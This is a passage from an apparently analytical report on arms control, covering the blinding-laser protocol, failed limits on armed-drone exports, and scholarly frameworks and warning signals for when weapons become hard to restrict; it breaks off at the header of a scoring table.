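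A ban on use alone is also hard to police. During the Gulf War, an American soldier looking through a range-finder saw a red flash from an Iraqi bunker and lost the sight of one eye. Doctors found laser burns, but no one can tell from burns whether a weapon or another range-finder caused them. States could tolerate this uncertainty because a state that cheated would gain little from blinding lasers. The protocol was therefore worth signing by Meyer's test, which weighs the danger of undetected cheating against the danger of having no agreement.

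### What a forecaster would have said in June 1995

A forecaster in June 1995 would have had good reasons to be pessimistic about a ban. The army expected to approve production that month, a Chinese company was already looking for customers, and Washington opposed a protocol that it could probably veto. China had said almost nothing about its position. Most governments also wanted the Vienna conference to focus on landmines.

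Other public evidence suggested that a ban was still possible, much of it in the May report by Human Rights Watch. The report argued that the number of American programmes did not mean that "the cat is out of the bag", because many officers had doubts about the weapons' value, weight and reliability. The army admitted that it had no tactics or doctrine for using the LCMS. Human Rights Watch had an interest in making this case because it was campaigning for a ban, but a sceptic could have checked these points. A reasonable forecast might have put the chance of a ban that year somewhat below even, mostly because of doubt about whether the American government would change its position.

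Doswald-Beck writes that news of the Chinese and American weapons seemed discouraging at first, but it ended the indifference of many ministries that had thought such lasers were far in the future. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a post on the ICRC's blog, argues more generally that the best chance to restrict a new weapon comes in a brief "viability window", when a battle-ready version seems imminent but nobody has used it.

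MIRVs are a counterexample, since the alarm in Congress in 1969 did not produce a ban. Imminent production forces governments to decide, but what they decide depends on how much they want the weapon. The ban on blinding lasers also benefited from lucky timing. The army planned its next production review of the LCMS for early 1997, after units had tried out the first fifty. If the landmine campaign had brought about the CCW conference two years later than it did, the delegates might have faced an army that wanted to keep its lasers.

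### How the ban has held

The first challenge came from a US army lawyer, who wrote in November 1995 that the protocol's parties had meant to prohibit only mass blinding, and that blinding an individual soldier was still legal. Leahy and Evans protested that this reading would make the protocol meaningless. Perry rejected it in May 1996 and added that the Pentagon did not intend to pay to develop weapons it could not use.

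The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. More than a hundred states have joined, including China, Russia and, since 2009, the United States. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, published in November 2015, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof wrote that no party had violated the protocol and that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict.

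This record is impressive, but states might have ignored such a weak weapon even without the ban. The cancellation of the LCMS is better evidence that the ban mattered, because the army had wanted 2,500 and gave up a contract it had signed five weeks earlier. Norinco also appears to have taken its laser off the market.

Dazzlers, lasers meant to blind people only temporarily, put more strain on the ban. A beam that dazzles at long range can permanently damage eyes closer up, as the two ranges advertised for the ZM-87 show. Just before the protocol took effect, Human Rights Watch (1998) warned that the United States was undermining it by developing a green dazzling laser to protect the White House. American troops later used dazzlers in Iraq. The protocol allows this as long as the weapon wasn't designed to blind permanently, but an outsider can't easily establish what its designers intended.

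Military lasers have also caused repeated incidents in peacetime. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1989 not to endanger each other's forces with them, yet that autumn Americans reported four more incidents involving Soviet ships, one of which injured a crew member's sight. More recent complaints mostly concern China. In 2018 the United States said that Chinese lasers had caused minor eye injuries to two of its airmen near Djibouti. The Philippines said in 2023 that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some of its sailors, and in July 2025 Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a German aircraft over the Red Sea. China denied wrongdoing each time. None of these governments reported permanent blindness, so the incidents do not show that anyone has broken the protocol, which does not prohibit many hostile uses of lasers.

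Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* objects that the ban forbids states to use a laser designed to blind a soldier but lets them burn the same soldier to death with a laser. It adds that the case for the ban assumed blindness was permanent, which medical progress may disprove. A cure would weaken the argument that blinding causes unnecessary suffering, though a soldier blinded today still has little prospect of one.

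### A precedent for autonomous weapons?

Campaigners have often cited Protocol IV as a model for banning autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written for CCW delegates in November 2015, pointed out that both weapons raised fears of proliferation and offended public conscience. It also argued that states had banned blinding lasers without holding back other laser technology, so a ban on autonomous weapons need not hold back robotics.

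Crootof replied the same month, arguing that the laser ban had succeeded because of features that autonomous weapons mostly lack. In 1995, states knew exactly what they were giving up and had substitutes, including dazzlers. Autonomous weapons are already in use, can react faster than any human, and have no agreed definition. An inspector would also struggle to tell whether a person or a computer had chosen a target. She thought states might still regulate such weapons and proposed a new framework treaty with separate protocols on issues such as accountability and proliferation.

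Human Rights Watch had already conceded that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, and concluded that this made a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent. Crootof objected that Human Rights Watch had not considered how the same difference would affect states' willingness to agree to one. Her objection is sound, because armies will be reluctant to give up a weapon that could transform warfare, however urgent a ban may be.

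The ICRC blog post concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because autonomous weapons do not cause a distinctive injury, but argues that the lesson about timing still applies. That lesson is hard to apply if Crootof is right that autonomous weapons are already in service, because they would no longer be imminent.

Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, accept that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons differ. Blinding lasers formed a recognisable category with a familiar and frightening effect, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. They therefore recommend that campaigners seek a positive duty to keep humans in control of weapons instead of a ban on a type of weapon. If they are right, the more useful precedent in Protocol IV may be Article 2, which regulates how states use all their lasers, including those they may keep.

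## Armed drones: export limits that did not hold

In 1987, fourteen years before the United States first armed a Predator drone, seven governments agreed to limit exports of large unmanned aircraft under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). They were worried about the spread of nuclear missiles, and the rules covered drones almost incidentally. The regime held back American sales of armed drones but did not stop other countries from making and selling them. By November 2026 more than fifty countries had large armed drones, and the United States had twice reinterpreted the regime so that it could sell more of its own.

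### Rules written for missiles

The MTCR is a political commitment, not a treaty. Its partner countries, now 35, agree to apply common guidelines through their own export laws. The guidelines divide goods into two categories. Category I includes complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, governments should have "a strong presumption to deny" requests for these systems, whatever their purpose, and may approve them only on "rare occasions". Governments may never export factories for making these systems. Category II includes unmanned aircraft with the same range but a smaller payload, which governments can approve case by case.

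The payload threshold was 500 kilograms because that was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. Cruise missiles are unmanned aircraft, and a large enough drone could deliver the same warhead, so the MTCR's annex handbook (2017) lists target drones and reconnaissance drones next to cruise missiles. The rules apply whether or not a drone carries weapons or returns to base. The Reaper, the best-known American armed drone, returns after an attack, but it falls into the same category as a ballistic missile because it can carry well over 500 kilograms. An F-16 fighter can carry more and drop nuclear bombs, but the regime doesn't cover it because it has a pilot.

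The partners promised only to restrain their sales. Each could still build and keep as many armed drones as it liked, and use them in war. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) notes that the United States went on to carry out thousands of drone strikes. In this respect the regime was nearly the opposite of the Geneva Protocol on gas, which banned use but let states keep their stocks.

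A limit on supply works only if every country that can make the weapon and might sell it agrees. If only two countries make a drone, they can keep it from a customer by refusing to sell, but once a third is willing to sell, the customer gets its drones anyway and the first two lose the sale. As more countries learn to build drones, more of them must agree to the limit, and each exporter has less reason to keep to it.

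### From three countries to more than fifty

The United States carried out its first armed drone strike in Afghanistan in November 2001. Palestinians began reporting Israeli drone strikes in 2004, though Israeli officials admitted to them only in 2022. Britain received two Reapers in 2007, the first export of armed drones according to Guardian figures reprinted in Truthdig's *The Global Drone Trade, by the Numbers*. Armed models were still rare in the early 2010s, when they made up 11 of the 439 drones that countries traded over several years. Drone Wars UK's *The UK's forgotten war* says armed drones were limited to those three countries until a little over a decade ago.

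Later totals vary widely because researchers count different things. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, counts countries that hold armed medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, which are large and reusable, such as the Reaper. It leaves out one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target. Its *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) gives a total of 48 countries in March 2025, and the latest version of its list, *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), has 54. Some entries are doubtful. Jordan may have retired its drones, and Turkish forces, rather than Somali forces, may be flying those in Somalia.

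The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington research institute, counts transfers of military drones of any size, armed or unarmed. *droning on*, a post in the newsletter The Filing Drawer, found 633 transfers in the dataset and describes this as an undercount because of secrecy. Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* counts drone users instead, including armed groups.

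| Source | Date | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Wars UK | Early 2010s | 3 | Countries with armed drones |
| Vision of Humanity | 2018 | 16 | Countries using drones |
| Vision of Humanity | 2023 | 40 | Countries using drones |
| Vision of Humanity | 2018 | 6 | Armed groups with at least one drone attack |
| Vision of Humanity | 2023 | 91 | Armed groups with at least one drone attack |
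| CNAS | 1995 to September 2023 | 633 | Known transfers of military drones |
| Drone Wars UK | November 2026 | 54 | Countries with large reusable armed drones |

China, which is not an MTCR partner, was the first country to sell armed drones widely. Saudi Arabia ordered Chinese drones in 2014, and Nigeria and Iraq had some by early 2015. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Egypt and Jordan soon followed. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, recorded when countries sought and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. They found that a country's form of government made no significant difference until 2010, but that non-democracies then became more likely to get armed drones because China had entered the market. The Chinese drones did not always work well. By 2019 Iraq reportedly had only one working, and Jordan had put its six up for sale.

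Iran had an armed drone in service by about 2014. In March 2016 the Turkish company Baykar delivered its first six Bayraktar TB2s to the Turkish army, which was using them against Kurdish militants by September. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and used them very effectively that autumn in its war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan put them into service so quickly that Turkish contractors may have been flying them. Since the start of 2021, 24 countries have obtained their first armed drones from Turkey, while Chinese exports have declined.

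The TB2 also did well in the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but by August 2022 it was rarely seen. *UAVs* (2026), from the London research institute IISS, concludes that large drones are too vulnerable within range of good air defences. Both armies turned to small ones, including first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target by watching live video. According to IISS, drones now cause more casualties in the war than any other weapon.

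Start-ups and volunteers build many of Ukraine's small drones from commercial motors, batteries and electronics. Only about 10 per cent of the country's drone companies worked in the field before 2022. Goxho (2026) reports that Ukraine expects to make seven million drones this year. In *The ungoverned sky*, Paterson and Khalil (2026) write that nearly anyone with a credit card and a data signal can now get a drone.

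These small drones fall far below the MTCR's 500-kilogram payload threshold. So does Iran's Shahed-136, a long-range one-way attack drone that Russia has fired at Ukraine in large numbers and other countries have copied. The Shahed is much closer than a Reaper to what the regime's founders had in mind, because it flies to a distant target and doesn't return.

### The declaration of 2016

In October 2016 the United States tried to add rules on use by publishing a joint declaration on the export and use of armed drones with 44 other countries. The number of signatories later passed fifty. According to *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade* (Jensen, 2016), they agreed that the law of armed conflict and human rights law apply to armed drones, that exports should follow existing arms control norms, that governments should report exports "where appropriate", and that talks should continue. The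 declaration was not binding and did not require any country to refuse a sale.

The Express Tribune's *US, other countries issue declaration on export, use of armed drones* reported that China, Russia, Israel, France and Brazil did not sign the declaration. India and the UAE also stayed out, and Turkey is missing from the list of first signatories in JD Supra's *Armed drone export control update*. The declaration therefore lacked China and Turkey, the two countries that would sell the most armed drones to new owners over the next decade. An article in Lawfare, an online journal of law and security, correctly predicted that autumn that the declaration would probably have little effect on the spread of armed drones.

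The signatories planned to start negotiating detailed standards in spring 2017. By then Donald Trump had become president, and Defense News' *Uncertainty at State Department holding up new agreement on armed drones* reported that the talks were waiting for political appointees. A small group led by the United States began drafting later that year. The *Joint civil society statement on US-led drone export initiative*, issued by the British campaign group Article 36 and its allies, called the original principles weak and vague. Other critics thought the principles fell below the standards the United States already applied to its own exports. In 2018 Article 36 understood that the US-led group was still working on its commitments, but the effort produced no international agreement.

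Since then, governments have mostly debated whether to open talks. UNIDIR's *Increasing transparency, oversight and accountability of armed unmanned aerial vehicles* (2023) examined possible forums for such talks, including the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee and a conference outside the UN. In March 2024, 21 countries proposed an exchange of views, according to SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a chapter of its 2025 yearbook. SIPRI reports in its 2026 yearbook that there is still no binding agreement dedicated to armed drones and that the war in Ukraine has made consensus harder to reach.

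### How the United States loosened its own rule

The United States at first applied the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) strictly to its largest drones. In February 2021 the Congressional Research Service named Britain, France, Germany and Italy as buyers of American Category I drones. All four were partners in the regime, as was Spain, which had also received Reapers by then.

American manufacturers and their supporters argued that this restraint only helped competitors. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American air-power think tank, wrote that the rules were driving security partners "into the arms of China", which gained influence and intelligence from the sales. In June 2017 CNAS had advised the Trump administration to treat drones more like ordinary aircraft, and to sell armed ones to close partners that accepted principles for their proper use.

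Trump's officials first tried to change the regime by moving slower drones from Category I to Category II. Partners can amend the lists only by consensus, and the others refused. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would unilaterally treat Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II. Ford (2020), the assistant secretary of state in charge of the policy, presented this in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* as a responsible way for the United States to apply the presumption of denial. The White House said more directly that outdated standards hurt American industry and gave countries outside the regime an unfair advantage.

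The second reinterpretation went further. On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review requests for advanced drones the way it reviews those for fighter jets. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact* (2025) reported that the change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. An American official said the United States aimed to lead the drone market and stop losing sales to Turkey and China, according to DroneXL's *U.S. reopens Reaper exports* (2025).

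Supporters and critics of the US reinterpretation disagreed about its likely effects. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that spreading American drones and missiles to chosen partners is now part of the solution, and that the regime needs more radical reform. Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows 'manifestly unlawful' US strike on civilians* warns that other countries will also reinterpret agreements to suit themselves. That worry is reasonable because the regime has no court to overrule a member's interpretation. But the largest new exporters were already selling drones before the United States changed its interpretation.

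### Was a stronger limit ever possible?

One view is that the window for controlling armed drones never opened. A drone can film a border or relay radio signals as well as drop a bomb, so states have no more reason to give up drones than to give up aeroplanes. A drone can also watch a target for hours before attacking. If that makes strikes more precise, banning drones could lead armies to use less precise weapons.

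Armed drones have a mixed record on precision. SIPRI reports that drone strikes killed more than 940 civilians in six African conflicts between November 2021 and November 2024. One Nigerian strike in December 2023 killed at least 85 people at a religious festival. A drone can hit where its operator aims and still kill the wrong people if the operator has misidentified them. These figures don't show that other weapons would have killed fewer civilians. But governments that believe drones are precise will resist a ban whether or not they are right.

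The argument is convincing against a ban on possession, which no major military power has seriously considered. It is weaker against limits on exports and rules on use. Fighter jets are general platforms too, yet governments often refuse to sell them. On at least four occasions, stronger export limits or rules on use might have been possible.

From 2001 to 2007, the United States and Israel were the only countries using armed drones, and they could have agreed not to export them. Only two governments had to consent, and large drones are hard to hide once a buyer flies them. But the United States was at war and had no reason to think its lead would be short, and Canfil's study predicts that the leading country will refuse limits under those conditions. An agreement would also have slowed the spread of armed drones only until other countries could build their own.

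China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, and the partners turned it down because they doubted its controls on missile exports. Membership alone would probably not have stopped China from later opening up the market, because its CH-4 drone carries about 350 kilograms and falls into Category II. Turkey has been a partner since 1997 and could still sell the TB2 freely, because that drone carries only about 150 kilograms.

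Turkey has since moved beyond the smaller category with Baykar's Akinci, which carries about 1,500 kilograms and would fall in Category I. Drone Wars UK reports deliveries to Mali, Burkina Faso, Morocco and several other countries, and an agreement to produce it jointly in Saudi Arabia. The MTCR's guidelines bar partners from exporting factories for Category I systems. To restrain these sales, the partners would have needed both a lower payload threshold and a way to enforce it.

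In 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called on states to be open about how they acquired and used armed drones, to investigate misuse and to compensate victims. The platform argument is weak here, because a government could do all this and keep every drone it had. Kane, then the UN's head of disarmament, later wrote that the lack of immediate action was unsurprising. The measures needed the consent of the few countries already using armed drones, and the United States was carrying out some of its strikes in secret.

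The most promising period was 2016 and 2017, when the United States was leading the effort, about fifty countries had accepted the principles, and Turkey had not yet begun exporting the TB2. The signatories could probably have agreed on more detailed standards for transfer and use if the new administration had wanted them. Those standards would not have bound China, Israel or Turkey, and there is little sign that any of the three would have joined. As with the MIRV test ban in 1969, nobody made an offer serious enough to test whether they would.

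The window for limiting who could obtain armed drones therefore probably never opened after 1987, mainly because too few producers wanted a limit. But states probably missed a chance in 2017 to agree on modest common standards. Verification was never the obstacle for large drones, since Drone Wars UK can compile its list from satellite images, military parades, crash sites and press reports, and a government could do much better.

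A limit on making or selling small drones would be very hard to monitor, because outsiders can't tell a shipment of motors for racing drones from one for weapons, and a workshop can assemble an FPV drone in an ordinary building. An agreement on their use might still be possible, since victims and cameras would provide some evidence of violations.

### The signals in order

| Date | What outsiders could see | Type of signal |
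|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | China supplies Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Nigeria | Producer outside the regime |
| September 2016 | Turkey is using its own TB2 in combat | New producer inside the regime |
| October 2016 | China, Israel and Russia stay out of the declaration | Exporters unwilling to join |
| June 2017 | CNAS recommends looser American export rules | Domestic pressure to sell |
| July 2020 | The United States reinterprets the MTCR | Main supporter cites lost sales |
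| Autumn 2020 | Azerbaijan's drones help it defeat Armenia | Battlefield success |
| From 2021 | Turkey supplies one new country after another | Rapid spread |
| From 2022 | Ukraine builds small drones from commercial parts | Production that outsiders can't monitor |

Sales by producers outside the regime were the earliest and most useful of these signals. They began about five years before the war in Nagorno-Karabakh, so a forecaster who waited for proof on the battlefield would have been late. That war also made large drones look stronger than they were. These drones kept spreading after Ukraine's experience with the TB2, probably because many buyers wanted them for use against insurgents with few air defences.

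Complaints about lost sales call for more caution, because exporters have an interest in making them. The UAE's experience partly supports these complaints. It bought Chinese drones while it could not get American ones, and by September 2022 it had reportedly also received 20 TB2s. But the MTCR was not the only obstacle to American sales. The United States approved a sale of armed Reapers to the UAE in 2020, after the first reinterpretation, and the Biden administration then paused it for political reasons. The UAE is still asking for the Reapers.

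The regime's weakest point was its published payload threshold of 500 kilograms, and this was visible before Turkey exported its first TB2. Anyone who compared that threshold with the TB2's payload in 2016 could have seen that Turkey would be able to export an effective armed drone without breaking the rules.

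## What makes a weapon hard to restrict, and the signals that follow

The MIRV test ban failed mainly because the United States wanted the weapon, and limits on drone exports failed mainly because too many producers wanted to sell. Scholars have compared many more weapons to find general reasons why states accept some limits and reject others. Most of their explanations describe lasting properties of a weapon, but a forecaster needs signs to watch for as the weapon develops.

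### What states will give up

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, surveyed the legal history of weapons from poison to nuclear bombs and identified six properties that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate. Crootof (2015) drew eight factors from past attempts at bans. Scharre and Lamberth compared the two lists and reduced them to desirability (whether states want a limit) and feasibility (whether they can make one work).

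| | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Effectiveness | Ineffectiveness; other ways to do the same job | Military value |
| Kind of harm | Medical compatibility (whether field hospitals can treat the wounds) | Unnecessary suffering; indiscriminate effects | Horribleness |
| Threat to the existing order | Disruptiveness | – | Part of horribleness |
| Stage of development | Novelty; deployment | – | Changes over time |
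| Public opinion | Notoriety | Public concern | – |
| Wording and earlier rules | – | Clear, narrow bans; prior regulation | Clarity; success with similar weapons |
| States involved | – | Commitment by enough states | Number of states needed |
| Compliance | – | – | Ability to obey and to verify |

Watts, Crootof, and Scharre and Lamberth all put military value first or close to it among the things that make a weapon hard to restrict. Watts finds that states have rarely given up a truly effective weapon, whether it wins wars or, like flamethrowers and submarines, reaches enemies that nothing else could. According to Crootof, most failed bans covered weapons that worked extremely well and did a job no other weapon could do. Scharre and Lamberth point out that nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, yet gas is the one that states have banned. By contrast, Germany readily withdrew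 a saw-backed bayonet in the First World War after reports that Allied troops were torturing and killing soldiers who carried it.

Military value is hard to use in a forecast because analysts tend to judge it after they know what happened. Watts treats gas as a weapon of little military advantage. Crootof treats it as an exception, a useful weapon that states banned anyway. Scharre and Lamberth note that even the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and aim. Experts still disagree about gas after a century, so they will find a new weapon even harder to assess. Crootof's last factor, states' commitment, has a similar weakness. She calls it the best indicator that a ban will succeed, but whether states will commit is most of what a forecaster is trying to predict.

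The lists also differ on disruptive weapons. Scharre and Lamberth count a threat to the existing order as a reason for wanting a ban, while Watts counts it as a reason to expect the ban to fail. Both can be true of the same weapon. The medieval Church banned the crossbow, which threatened mounted nobles, but armies kept using it. Britain would have gained the most from a ban on submarines because it had the most to lose from them, but weaker navies had reason to keep them for the same reason.

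Crootof's recommendation of narrow bans is also compatible with Scharre and Lamberth's recommendation of complete ones, if the ban covers a small, clearly described class of weapons and forbids them in all circumstances. Rules that allow a weapon only against some targets are fragile. Scharre and Lamberth's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Britain and Germany, which at first bombed only military targets in the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler launched the Blitz.

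### Why inspection can be dangerous

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms control is rare because inspectors might learn too much. States arm to get a better bargain from their rivals, but they could negotiate the same bargain and save the money. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why they rarely do, because a state could prove its good faith by letting inspectors go anywhere. An agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that a rival would do better by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement.

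A simplified version of their model shows how this works. Suppose two states have banned the imaginary runway glider, and the ban is worth 30 points to each. A state that cheats for a year uses 2 points and has a 20 per cent chance of building enough gliders to gain 100 points, so cheating brings in 18 points on average (0.2 × 100 − 2). The state loses the ban's 30 points if it succeeds, because the gliders then become known and the ban ends, or if its rival catches it first. If the rival catches half of the attempts that have not yet succeeded, the ban ends 60 per cent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) and the average loss is also 18 points, so a state gains on average by cheating only if the rival catches fewer than half.

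Suppose a ban is workable only if at least 50 per cent of violations would be detected. If satellites alone would detect only 30 per cent, the ban needs inspectors, but inspectors who open every hangar will also see the air defences. If a state can safely allow only enough access for 40 per cent detection, no agreement is possible. If its hangars hold few other secrets and it can allow enough access for 80 per cent, the two sides can agree on any level between 50 and 80 per cent.

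Suppose a better design raises the cheat's yearly chance of success from 20 to 30 per cent. The rival then needs to catch about 90 per cent of cheats, and even the state with few secrets cannot offer that level of detection. Faster production can therefore close the window for arms control even though both governments still want the ban.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several arms races. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. They could not agree on limits for air and land forces, partly because a state could quickly turn airliners into bombers and conscripts into an army. Inspectors might have solved that problem, but they would also have seen that Britain had let its stocks run dangerously low. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard",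 since France relied on a British promise of help against Germany.

A refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks, because a state may be trying to protect its leader. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible both for hiding the weapons programmes and for protecting Saddam. He had good reason to fear the inspectors, because the CIA had infiltrated their teams while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

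Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own plants. The two sides later agreed to inspect far fewer places. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

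The trade-off explains these cases well, but Coe and Vaynman go too far in calling it the main impediment to arms control. It doesn't explain why the MIRV test ban failed, since some of the American government's advisers thought the ban needed no inspectors.

### When military and civilian versions look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives two reasons why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. A technology that looks the same in military and civilian use needs closer inspection, and inspecting one that armed forces and industry use for many purposes exposes more secrets.

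Suppose a factory makes crop-survey drones with the same airframe as the banned glider. A rival cannot tell the two apart in satellite images, so it needs inspectors inside the factory. The owners lose little by admitting them if the factory makes nothing else, but if it also makes the air force's reconnaissance drones and the country's best export batteries, the inspectors will learn about those too.

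Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies in this way. Some changed category over time, which gave them 29 episodes:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from civilian versions | Best prospects (2 episodes), such as long-range missiles after 1970 | Some limits, with little or no inspection (16), such as warships |
| Hard to tell from civilian versions | Some limits, often with close inspection (6), such as nuclear technology | A "dead zone" with almost no limits (5), such as cyber weapons, and drones since 2006 |

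The exception in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which states agreed to without any effective means of verification.

The most useful cases for a forecaster are those in which a technology changed category. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s the two were easier to tell apart, because the missiles sat in silos while the space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. Spacecraft became harder to classify. Early satellites had obvious purposes, but by the 1970s a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all of them failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, while the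 Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it.

Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of the SALT I missile talks, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing difference between military and civilian rockets, and have good evidence for it. In 1962 American intelligence could already find the main Soviet space-launch facilities but could not separate the civilian programme from the military one. By 1971 it could, which it attributed to differences in design and launch facilities. But each side still needed satellites to count the other's silos, so the agreement probably required both changes.

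Drones fit the theory less well. Vaynman and Volpe put all drones since 2006 in the dead zone, although verification was never the main obstacle to limits on large armed drones. They claim only that technology matters when other things are equal, not that it decides the outcome.

### From properties to signals

A weapon's fixed properties can suggest whether states are likely to accept a limit on it, but not when they will stop being willing to. For example, *Autonomous weapons* (Watts, 2016) applied the six properties to those weapons and judged a widely ratified treaty unlikely in the immediate future, largely because the weapons' effectiveness was uncertain. That forecast doesn't identify an event that would change it. Uncertainty about effectiveness can also make states more willing to accept a limit, as it did for missile defence in 1972.

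A useful signal needs a date, which should be when outsiders could first see the event. That may be years after it happened. The signal also needs to refer to a particular restriction, because a new exporter may ruin a limit on sales without affecting a rule on use.

Proven battlefield value is the most obvious signal, because all the lists weight effectiveness heavily. A first success may not last, as happened with gas, so later orders for the weapon are better evidence of lasting value than the success itself.

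Armed forces may also plan around a weapon. They write doctrine for it, train units to use it and retire whatever it replaced, so they lose the substitute that would have made a ban tolerable. Some of their officers will also oppose restrictions on it. Watts describes widely deployed weapons as "prohibition resistant, but by no means prohibition proof". Campaigns against landmines began around 1970 and won a ban in 1997, though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. States have been somewhat more willing to accept rules on how they use widely deployed weapons than to ban them.

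A new producer outside an agreement can undercut its export limits, as China did with armed drones, and this gives members a reason to loosen their own rules.

A leading state's wish to keep its lead is harder to interpret as a signal. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes agreements that aim at disarmament, at stability and at advantage, and Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, observes that great powers have often used arms control to lock in an advantage. A leader may therefore be eager for a treaty that keeps its rival behind. The warning sign is a leader that rejects every limit its rival could accept.

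Violations matter most when others copy them. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. A forecaster should therefore watch how the victim responds to the first violation.

Two signals suggest that a restriction is becoming harder to verify. The first is that the weapon passes the last stage of development that others can observe, as in the 1969 warning about MIRV flight tests. The second is that military and civilian versions become more alike, as spacecraft did in the 1970s, so the same evidence could fit either a violation or ordinary civilian activity.

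The last signal appears in the negotiations. If every state has to agree to a text, each can strike out whatever would block its plans. Crootof describes the resulting dilemma for autonomous weapons. States would not sign a treaty with a broad definition, because it would cover systems they already rely on, but a definition narrow enough to win them over might cover nothing they have or are likely to build soon.

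But many successful bans are narrow, so narrowing alone is not a bad sign. The blinding laser protocol did not ban production, and the Pentagon still cancelled a weapon the army had ordered. Narrowing is a bad sign when the draft no longer forbids anything that a necessary state has, has ordered or is developing.

| Signal | Counts as seeing it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Proven battlefield value | Other armies order or copy the weapon after a battle | Defenders find a counter, or armies that used it cut their orders |
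| Forces planned around the weapon | Published doctrine, permanent units, retirement of the older weapon | Small trial purchases, no doctrine, a working substitute |
| Producers outside any agreement | A non-member's first delivery to a foreign buyer | The producer joins, or depends on parts that members control |
| A leading state guarding its lead | It rejects every limit that would bind its rival equally | Its officials expect rivals to catch up soon, or its legislature won't pay |
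| Violations that others copy | The victim or another state openly adopts the weapon | The violator denies the breach and nobody follows |
| Last observable stage passed | A completed test series, or tests that move indoors or into simulation | A new sensor, an offer of inspections, or an agreed counting rule |
| Military and civilian versions converging | Armies buy commercial models, or negotiators dispute whether a civilian system counts | A distinct military design or way of deploying it appears |
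| Draft texts losing their prohibitions | Successive drafts exempt weapons that states have or plan | The narrower text would still stop a programme |

The list leaves out hostility between governments because hostility alone is a poor guide, as the superpowers' Cold War agreements show. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, dismisses the idea that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals. It is probably right about such weapons, but the signals on battlefield value and military planning already cover them.

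Public outcry and changes of leader are also left out, because neither clearly signals that the window is closing. Outcry helped to produce the landmine ban, but Crootof notes that decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons had not produced a similar ban. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that the uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can make agreements possible. But new American presidents had the opposite effect on the ABM Treaty in 2001 and on the armed-drone talks in 2017.

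## How far the signals can be trusted

Warning signs drawn from five weapons will fit those same five weapons. A fairer test would use only what outsiders could see by a fixed date before each outcome, and would also apply the signs to weapons that were not used to derive them.

### The five cases scored

The table below scores each weapon shortly before its outcome. The first three columns cover cases where states missed, lost or never had the restriction, and the last two cover cases where they obtained it. A signal counts as a false alarm if it appeared when states were about to agree on a first limit, and as a reversal if it appeared before they regained a limit they had lost.

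| Signal | MIRV test ban, April 1970 | ABM Treaty, mid-2001 | Drone export limits, end of 2016 | Gas, early 1922 | Blinding lasers, June 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
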